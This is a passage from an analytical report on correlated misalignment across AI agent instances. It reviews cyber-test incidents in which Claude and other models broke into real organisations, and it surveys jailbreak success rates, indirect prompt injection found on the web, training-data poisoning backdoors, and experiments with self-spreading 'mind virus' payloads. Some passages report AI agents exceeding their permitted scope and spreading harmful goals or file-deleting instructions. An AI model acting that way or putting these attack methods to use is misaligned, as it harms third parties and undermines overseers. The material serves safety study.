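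UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of these runs, the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were runs of Claude Mythos 5. The ten were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

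| Setting | Model | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with the false "no internet" statement | Several Claude models | 6 of 141,006, an unknown number of them sealed |
| UK AISI's challenge, internet open | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| UK AISI's challenge, internet open | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| UK AISI's challenge, internet open | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
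| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

Anthropic warns that the percentages for its simulated exercise are probably too high, because the software that runs it is designed to draw out bad behaviour. Response rates depend on the model and the rest of the context as well as the trigger. Mythos 5 responded in a fifth of the runs in one setting and four fifths in another, while most of the models in UK AISI's challenge didn't respond at all.

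In most of the misconfigured tests that ended in a break-in, the instance had first become stuck. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its proper target without success before it found the real company. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried repeatedly to give up, but the command for that was broken. Every instance had the false statement, but they got stuck at different times and for different reasons. An outage at a service that thousands of agents depend on would leave them all stuck at the same time.

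### Different stances from the same words

The false statement also didn't lead all the instances to the same conclusion. Mythos 5 and the internal research model mostly described the internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, and treated the machines it attacked as part of the challenge.

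These differences affected what could stop them. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 transcript with added evidence that the company was real, the rate of action against it fell only from 69 to 67 percent. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23 percent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Moderate evidence that the internet was real did not significantly change Mythos 5's behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from uploading its malicious package by the original route.

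It is therefore unclear how much the false statement contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic first attributed them mainly to an operational failure that had misled its models. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still counted the statement as a contributing factor, and advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. By September, the company thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. On that view, the statement served partly as an excuse, and a model with better judgement would have stopped.

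Models from other developers made the same mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models, which had also been told they had no internet access, exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor reported that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. These developers don't share weights, so the overlap must come largely from the environment, and using a mixture of models can't remove that part of the correlation.

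### From a reply to an attack

Grok's instances needed to hold their stance for only one reply, because each hateful post did its harm as soon as it appeared and didn't depend on the others. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions, looking for email accounts, phone numbers and money, before it could publish its package. A prompt that makes every instance say something hateful within minutes may not make any of them carry out a long plan.

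Another of Anthropic's replay experiments suggests that a shared instruction loses influence as an instance's own recent actions begin to outweigh it. The researchers went back to points near Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

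A harmful line might fade in the same way in an agent busy with ordinary work, though the experiment tested only a helpful line. But an agent that has already started on a harmful course has a record of it in its context, and would probably continue for some time after the operator corrected the prompt. xAI could end the Grok outbreak by preventing new replies. With long-running agents, the operator would also have to find and stop those already at work.

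## Viral jailbreaks and text that many instances read

A company can delete a harmful line it finds in its own system prompt, but most of what its instances read is written by people it doesn't control, including users, website owners and contributors to public code. An outsider could try to misalign many instances by circulating a jailbreak for users to apply, putting instructions where agents will read them, or planting a trigger in a future model's training data.

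### Jailbreaks that users share

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model drop its safety rules. Most have little effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it gets answers that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution, and narrow harmful if it unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

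The idea became prominent in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automatic search for strings of characters that jailbreak a model. Adding one of these strings to almost any harmful request made the model answer it. The search needed access to the internals of open models, but some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers couldn't see. So one fixed text could work on several companies' models, whatever the user was asking for.

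How well a fixed jailbreak text works now varies widely between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 known components, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance, and tried them on four leading models. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the guided ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general-use model built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

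The test left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, and those still get through. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack and found that fixed disguises almost never worked any more, while adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. UK AISI needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the security firm Penligent, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. These findings don't contradict Timm and colleagues' result of zero, because UK AISI had specialists working on the problem and, before release, OpenAI mitigated the attacks they reported.

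Finding a universal jailbreak also takes longer than it did. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold increase between two model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the protection varies by subject. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing a few catastrophic kinds of misuse, so their protections might not cover a trigger that made agents delete files or leak passwords.

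### How long a jailbreak lasts

Developers patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues expected copied prompts to do badly and rewrote the ones they used. The underlying trick often still works after the patch. For the same reason, UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find methods similar to those OpenAI had just fixed.

The best-documented repair is that of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. These eighteen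 days are a poor guide to how fast a company would patch a model still in use, because nobody could exploit Fable 5 while access was suspended. Anthropic proposes to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

OpenAI searches for universal jailbreaks in advance. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for this automated search, and the company also reproduces, mitigates and retests those that others report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

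A jailbreak can also go viral without working. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples behind one publicised jailbreak claim and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* attributes the June export order to a jailbreak that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published days earlier, whereas Anthropic attributes it to Amazon's report. Using its own catalogue of known attacks, 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short.

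### Why virality is not simultaneity

Even a jailbreak that always works affects an instance only if a user applies it. Suppose that over three days, 20,000 people each use one in a ten-minute conversation. Three days contain 4,320 minutes, so the average number of jailbroken conversations open at any moment is 20,000 × 10 / 4,320, or about 46. That is very few for a product with millions of users. The same 20,000 uses would overlap far more if each started a ten-hour agent job, but people who share jailbreaks mostly want an answer to a question.

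People who use the same jailbreak also want different answers. One asks for a phishing email, another asks for an obscene poem, and many just want to see whether the jailbreak works. The typical jailbroken instance has adopted something like a stance of helping its user whatever the rules. Its aim is still the user's, so 20,000 such instances have no aim in common. Jailbreaks can do great harm, but mainly through the most dangerous individual user, and that harm doesn't depend on anyone else using the same text on the same day.

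The exception is one attacker using many instances. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, as Anderson recounts, a hacking group had Claude break the group's work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave these to other Claude instances. All the instances served the group's purpose, but the group had to give each one its part. This kind of large-scale misuse doesn't require a viral text.

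### Instructions in shared pages and code

Prompt injection doesn't need a cooperating user. Someone puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working, such as a web page, email, code comment or package description, and the agent treats them as commands. This is possible because a model receives the instructions it should follow and the material it should only read as one stream of text. Labels mark which parts come from the operator, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give them different authority, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will follow that training.

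Prompt injections are already on the web, though most are crude. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Their writers copied heavily, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. More than half were meant to disrupt, typically by making the model return random numbers instead of doing its task. Many others were meant to keep AI crawlers away from personal data or copyrighted work. Only 13 were attempts to steal information.

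Google also scanned the web, excluding most social media, and found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and deterrence. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it started from a low base and showed little sophistication.

Skilled attackers do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. Typically, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action, such as adding a backdoor to a codebase, and then gave its user a final answer that didn't reveal it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5 percent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 independent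 attempts. Successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition.

Models have since become better at resisting attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the per-query failure rate against OpenAI's automated injection attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, down from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8.

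Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 has become worse at blocking prompt injections. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on one outside benchmark and scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use. These claims could both be true if Simula was comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview.

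Like the 7 percent in UK AISI's continuation test, these percentages are averages over many texts, and an attacker would use the best one. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models, so a good text could have a response rate well above the average. But their attackers could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. Someone who plants text on a web page can only guess the tasks and tools of the agents that will read it.

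An injection usually changes an agent's stance only slightly. The agent mistakes an outsider's instruction for part of its job, follows it, and goes back to work. But the injection's writer chooses the action, so every agent that follows it does roughly the same thing. Jailbroken chatbots lack this common aim. The writer could also instruct agents to copy the injection elsewhere.

### How many agents read the same page

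How many instances a text reaches depends on how often agents load the same sources, and there seem to be no published figures on that. A rough estimate can assume that agents' reading follows Zipf's law over a million sources, and that each job loads 50 of them, chosen independently. Under Zipf's law, which is common in website traffic and word use, the second most popular item gets about half as much use as the first, the third about a third as much, and so on.

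| Popularity of the source | Share of all loads | Jobs that read it, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 6.9% | about 97,000 |
| 100th | 0.07% | about 3,400 |
| 10,000th | 0.0007% | about 35 |

If someone altered the hundredth most popular source, and the response rate fell within the competition's range of 0.5 to 8.5 percent, agents in 17 to 290 of the 100,000 jobs would follow the injection. For the most popular source, the range would be about 490 to 8,300. These assumptions are crude. In practice, agents writing in one programming language load the same few libraries, so the affected jobs would probably be of one kind. Still, judging from the table, only a very small number of sources could reach a large share of all agents.

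Those sources are also the hardest for strangers to alter. In Khodayari and colleagues' sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, site operators had placed 81 percent of the injections on their own sites, and under 2 percent were in comments and other user posts. Most people who write injections can apparently reach only the agents that happen to visit their own sites.

How quickly a malicious change reaches different instances depends on the kind of source. A change to a live web page affects every job that opens the page afterward. Changes to software packages spread more slowly because many projects stay on one version until somebody updates it. Agents at different companies might therefore encounter the same poisoned package weeks apart, and its maintainers may withdraw it before some of them do.

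The obstacles are smaller inside one organisation whose agents share a code repository. Coding agents commonly start by reading an instruction file at the root of the repository, so one bad edit to that file could reach nearly every agent that later works there. Dziemian and colleagues placed their test injections in similar material, including configuration files, code comments and proposed changes to cloned public repositories.

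### Grok 4's surname

Public text can also affect many instances without anyone intending it. In July 2025, a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts on X, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation of two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When a user asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about the MechaHitler episode. When a user asked what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said, to match the company's view.

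The posts that inspired the meme dated from 8 July. By 13 July, Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of the new model, was giving its surname as Hitler, and people had replicated the answer repeatedly, according to a post quoted by TechIssuesToday. The meme could reach the model this quickly, without retraining, because the model looked the text up each time.

The response rate therefore seems to have been high among instances that received the question. Reach was low, since few people ask a chatbot for its surname until they hear that the answer is funny. The stance amounted to little more than a wrong answer about a name, and xAI did not report that the instances went on to behave in keeping with it. This is a weak route to serious harm, but it shows that a model may treat what the public writes about it as information about who it is, and give the same answer across many conversations.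 An agent that looked up how models like itself behave in cybersecurity tests would now find plenty of accounts of break-ins. The surname case can't show whether reading them would make the agent more likely to attempt one.

xAI's remedy was another broadcast. It added lines to the system prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later appended the words "even when asked".

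### Triggers planted in training

A jailbreak or an injection has to work on the model as already trained. An attacker who can influence the training data may instead be able to plant a backdoor, choosing both the trigger and the behaviour. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its context.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random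 tokens.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but it is harder to be sure that a developer will collect them and not filter them out.

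These 250 documents trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. In a second set of experiments, on an existing open model, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. In a third set, which came closer to misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger words were present. Here too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

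Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that made models malfunction, change language or stop refusing requests. They didn't plant a goal, or any behaviour in which an agent pursues something over many steps, and they say that more complex behaviours might need more data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The models were also far smaller than those companies now deploy as agents.

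If a serious backdoor did survive, it would have several advantages over other triggers. The response rate could be close to 100 percent, since training would have taught the model the response, whereas an injection has to overcome training that resists it. The phrase could be a few odd words in a comment or a username, with no instruction or argument, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag it. Testers would be unlikely to come across it by chance. Every product built on the weights would have the backdoor, and the attacker could choose when to publish the phrase widely.

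The attacker still has to get the phrase in front of many instances at once, and faces the same difficulties in reaching them as with an injection. The attacker also has to wait much longer, because the documents have to be in place before training, months before anyone can use the result.

A planted trigger is weaker evidence for the hypothesis of a sudden shared turn than a trigger that works on an untampered model. A planted trigger shows that someone can build a weakness into a model, but the hypothesis concerns weaknesses that models already have, which an ordinary page or a careless prompt edit might expose without an attacker. Developers can defend against planted triggers by looking for poisoned documents before training and for backdoors afterwards, but searching the data will not find a bad disposition that nobody planted.

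Running several companies' models side by side would normally help against a planted trigger, because the trigger has no effect on a model that never learned it. But developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so poisoned pages that got past several companies' filters could plant the same trigger in models that share no weights.

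## Triggers that agents pass to one another

A self-copying trigger has to reach only one instance, because each instance it affects passes on the text, or something with the same effect, to others. With shared prompts, popular web pages and planted phrases, someone still has to get the text in front of many instances.

For an attacker, the drawback of relying on agents to pass on a trigger is that its spread depends on the response rate. A trigger that works on 1 percent of the instances that read it would still misalign 1,000 of them if it were on a page with 100,000 readers. But if the trigger has to copy itself, and each affected instance can show it to ten others, each converts only 0.1 others on average, and the trigger soon dies out. It keeps spreading only if each affected instance converts more than one other, on average, before something removes the trigger. This may happen when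 the instance's context ends, a maintainer deletes a file, or an operator stops the job. Epidemiologists call the average number of others that each case infects the reproduction number, R.

### The epidemic model

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied this reasoning to AI agents. In their model, all the agents pair off at random in every round. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers, and the trigger can pass only from the asker to the answerer. If the asker carries it and the answerer doesn't, the answerer catches it with probability β. Each carrier also loses it with probability γ per round. The share of agents that carry the trigger, c, then changes as follows:

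dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new carriers. The 2 appears because a carrier is the asker only half the time, and 1 − c is the probability that its partner is still clean. The second term counts the carriers that recover.

While carriers are rare, each one converts about β/2 other agents per round and stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so it converts about R = β/(2γ) others in total. The number of carriers grows at a rate of β/2 − γ per round, which is positive only if β is more than twice γ, meaning R is above 1. If R is 1 or less, the trigger dies out no matter how many agents carried it at first. If R is above 1, the share of carriers follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at 1 − 1/R. With an R of 2, half the agents end up carrying the trigger at any given time, and with an R of 10, 90 percent do.

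Suppose that every contact succeeds and no agent ever recovers. The growth rate is then 0.5 per round. On a logistic curve, the time from a starting share c₀ to one half is ln[(1 − c₀)/c₀] divided by the growth rate. For one agent in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, so half the population carries the trigger after about 28 rounds. A population of a billion would take only 14 rounds longer. (The equation lets carriers multiply continuously. If their number instead grows by half once per round, reaching half of a million agents takes about 34 rounds.)

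For the first 18 of those 28 rounds, fewer than 1 percent of the agents carry the trigger. Going from 1 percent to 90 percent then takes about 14 rounds. A population can therefore become misaligned quite suddenly, even though the trigger has been passing between agents for some time.

### One picture and a million agents

Gu and colleagues tested the model on agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads both text and images. Each agent had a role, a record of recent chats and an album of recent pictures. In each chat, one agent picked a picture from its album and sent it with a question about it to another agent, whose album kept a copy. The researchers altered one picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents would tend to pick it and then produce a harmful text that the researchers had chosen.

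In a group of 256 agents, the picture started in one agent's album. In round 16, 81 to 87 percent of the agents were producing exactly that text, and in round 24 about 98 percent were. These figures come from the more varied of two chat settings. Each album held ten pictures and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones, so an agent recovered when its album dropped the picture. When albums held only two pictures, the share in round 16 fell to 44 to 56 percent.

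In the best-known result, a simulation of a million agents, almost all the agents were producing harmful output within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a single infected agent, but their description of the experiment says that the infectious picture started in 1,024 agents' albums, to save computation. A single carrier could not have spread it to almost a million agents in that time, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average, which would give fewer than 300,000 after 31 rounds. Starting from one agent would have added only about 17 rounds, so the correction makes little difference to the conclusion.

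Some attempts with fainter alterations failed because the agents that received the picture stopped producing the harmful text, even though the picture kept spreading from album to album. Reach could be high while the response rate was low because the software copied the picture however the agent interpreted it. This can't happen when the agents themselves have to decide to pass a trigger on. Gu and colleagues also tried written instructions to spread harmful content, which infected no agents.

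When half the agents ran LLaVA and half ran InstructBLIP, a picture designed for both models infected nearly all the agents, so mixing models gave no protection in this case.

### Other early self-copying prompts

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier self-copying attacks differ mainly in how they are copied. The "AI worm" of Cohen, Bitton and Nassi and the "Prompt Infection" of Lee and Tiwari spread through shared memory that stores incoming text word for word, so the software made the copies. Yu and colleagues found strings that make a model repeat them as soon as it reads them. These spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else. Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues passed malicious instructions between agents that ran a simulated chemical plant and had very few tools. ClawWorm, by Zhang and colleagues, infects an agent's files when the agent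 runs contaminated installation instructions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) also discusses self-replicating attacks and possible defences.

Most of this work shows that agents can pass on harmful text. For many agents to suddenly become misaligned, they would also have to adopt a goal and act on it. Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested whether agents would adopt a goal from ordinary messages and then persuade other agents to adopt it. They call an idea that spreads this way a mind virus.

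### Six coding agents

The first set of experiments used a team of six agents working on a software project. They shared a workspace, took jobs from a common queue, could send each other private messages, and ran for 30 turns each. The five ordinary agents each kept a memory file. The researchers infected the sixth through its system prompt and left it with only a messaging tool.

Two of the four ideologies tested were benign: concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were harmful: the supremacy of AI over humans and the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany, in separate versions).

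It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so Papadopoulos and colleagues repeatedly selected and rewrote the texts, or payloads. Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrote a pool of candidates. The researchers ran each new version in four trials and scored it by how well the other agents took up the idea. Kimi then rewrote the best versions to make the next generation, typically for nine generations. The researchers used Kimi because Claude models refused to write the payloads.

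To measure infection, the researchers told each agent at the end that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one last turn to save what mattered to it. Another model then graded the agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored a 3, which required clearly advocating the ideology rather than merely recording that a colleague had mentioned it. This test is stricter than most, though it still measures what an agent writes more than what it does.

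Benign ideologies spread in nearly every model. The AI supremacy payload spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. Every attempt to breed a harmful ideology that would work on Haiku failed.

The payload changed Gemini agents' behavior as well as their opinions. In the most fully described case, agents dropped their assigned work and wrote manifestos, along with a script to insert the manifesto into every file in the workspace. Some also edited a startup file so that the message would survive. Agents that had begun the session with ordinary instructions discussed how to convert or "purge" agents that hadn't joined. The most serious action, a command sent to the cloud provider's internal service, occurred in only one of 20 trials, and none of the agents' actions did real damage. Even so,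 this is the clearest experimental case so far of agents persuading one another to adopt a harmful goal.

The infected agent caused much of this spread directly, because it could message every other agent. In a second arrangement, it could message only one other agent, which could message the rest. Payloads evolved in the first arrangement did badly in the second, usually because the intermediate agent didn't pass them on, which is the step an epidemic depends on.

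### Chains of agents that forget

The second set of experiments therefore measured how well an idea survives being passed on repeatedly. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then lost their contexts. Each agent had its own computer, with a memory file and a "soul file" of standing instructions that the software inserted into the system prompt whenever the agent woke. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. An agent counted as infected if its files held the idea and were likely to make it spread the idea at its next meeting. Infected agents then met new, uninfected partners, and each round of meetings counted as one hop.

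If the chance of infection per meeting is p, the trigger will spread through a large network when each carrier meets more than 1/p others, which is the same threshold as R > 1. Agents that carried one of the action payloads described below in their soul files infected their partners in 55 percent of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved the payload in another file succeeded only 17 percent of the time and would need six meetings, because they often overlooked the file when they woke up and never mentioned it. Whether a trigger passes the threshold can therefore depend on whether agents may edit their own system prompts.

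The ideologies bred in the coding team mostly failed to survive these chains intact, so the researchers bred new ones. Some of the new payloads lasted ten hops with most of their message preserved. Others spread equally well, but their content changed. An argument for American dominance became, after several hops, a note about depending on a particular type of computer system. A payload promoting AI supremacy blended with the helpful tone of the default soul file and ended as a remark about waiting for humans to set goals.

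This drift is a problem for the hypothesis of a sudden shared turn, which requires the instances to turn the same way. A trigger can reach a whole population and still leave its members with little in common. The breeding procedure countered the drift by including an order to copy the text word for word, but such an order also makes the trigger easier to recognise.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred payloads to make agents perform an action. One had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and another secretly altered a programming tool so that it marked every file they submitted. A third had them delete files from a user's home directory, and a fourth had them run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to leak secrets, had some success on Gemini but failed completely on Haiku.

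These results are weaker evidence of misalignment than the ones for ideologies, although they look worse. Agents that received the deletion payload read that they were on a shared machine and that a previous user had left rubbish behind. An agent that believed this and cleaned up was making an honest mistake. It would do the same damage as a misaligned agent, but it would probably stop once it learned whose files they were.

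### What made agents resist

Resistance to a harmful ideology didn't guarantee resistance to a harmful action:

| Model | AI supremacy ideology, in the coding team | Action payloads, in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

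Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when the researchers wrote the payload into its soul file. It typically refused the instructions and warned its partner about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although it sometimes gave in when its soul file was otherwise empty. Both models treated self-copying instructions as wrong in themselves. More capable models generally resisted better, but GPT-5.4 was a clear exception. The researchers bred the action payloads on Haiku, so the table may overstate how vulnerable Haiku is compared with the others.

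Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. A coding task protected agents mainly by distracting them, since an infected agent would return to its unfinished work and not pass the payload on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages and cut infection substantially.

The most effective protection was a paragraph in the soul file warning that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With this warning, the action payloads stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred new payloads to get past it, testing more than 150 on Haiku over 15 generations, and none spread beyond the first hop. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to remove the payload. However, the warning describes only instructions that openly ask to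 be copied, so it might not cover a trigger that spreads without such a request.

Many of the payloads had a peculiar style, with frequent references to resonance, nodes, persistence and machine consciousness. Much of this came from Kimi, whose first drafts contained the same themes before any selection. But removing these themes made the harmful ideologies spread less well on average. In two open models, Papadopoulos and colleagues also found an internal activity pattern associated with the style. Strengthening it made the models more likely to message another agent about their interests. This suggests that certain language may make a model more likely to spread an idea, whatever the idea is, although the researchers warn that the pattern may partly reflect the payloads' explicit instructions to spread.

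### The search for spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak. To test whether a payload could spread there, Papadopoulos and colleagues first built a private imitation. For the payload to spread, an agent had to pick it up from a post and then write a post that infected the next agent. The researchers found posts that infected one agent, but that agent's own post was always too diluted to infect another, even when the payload was harmless and the agents' soul files were empty.

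They had more success only after changing the installation script to overwrite the soul file of any agent that ran it. About 60 percent of attempts then succeeded over one hop on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent on GPT-5.4, while Haiku 4.5 resisted. This hybrid method avoids dilution because the script makes an exact copy, but it is closer to conventional malware than to persuading an agent to change.

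The researchers then searched a collection of posts from the real Moltbook, up to 18 March 2026. About 700,000 posts remained after they removed one large spam campaign. They used keywords to narrow these to 35,000, and Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. Next, the researchers looked for later posts that repeated the same links, phrases or ideas.

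In almost every case, one agent or a handful of agents had written nearly all the posts. The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum, save the rule in their memory and attach the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in near-perfect rhythm, probably under one person's control, produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instruction, but nothing indicates that they spread it to anyone else. When the seven accounts stopped posting, the others did too.

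A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest. Its posts drew more genuine activity, some of which continued for a while after the main account slowed down. It too had an installation command that replaced an agent's soul file, but other agents passed that command on in fewer than ten posts. The religion was also popular with people, so some of the activity may have come from human owners who found it funny.

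The search covered only explicit instructions to spread in public posts, so it could have missed subtler ideas or anything in the agents' private files. Even so, many attempts on a network of willing, talkative agents produced no visible epidemic, which matches what the researchers found in their imitation.

### Biases carried by numbers

A trigger might avoid suspicion if no message between agents contained anything objectionable. In March, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Thought Virus*. They relied on the fact that liking one thing can make a language model favour another, apparently unrelated thing. For example, a system prompt praising the number 613 makes Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

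The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find the ones most strongly linked to each of ten animals. They then set up a chain of six agents, told the first to love a certain number and spread that love, and let each agent talk to the next. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal, 200 times per conversation. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

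Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also shifted the agents' answers, so they serve as the baseline. After a conversation about the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 66 times as often as after a conversation about a random number. The second agent named it 25 times as often, the fourth about 8 times and the sixth about 6 times. The effect was smaller for most other animals, and by the end of the chain it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. A trigger that weakens like this as it passes along a chain won't spread from one agent to take over a population.

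Weckbecker and colleagues also tried to spread dishonesty. They chose numbers that made the model better or worse at a test of common misconceptions, and passed them along a chain of three agents. The average difference in accuracy between the two sets of numbers was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. These differences were statistically significant but very small, whereas an explicit instruction to be misaligned cut accuracy from 79 to 63 percent. Also, giving a wrong answer about a popular myth isn't the same as having a harmful aim.

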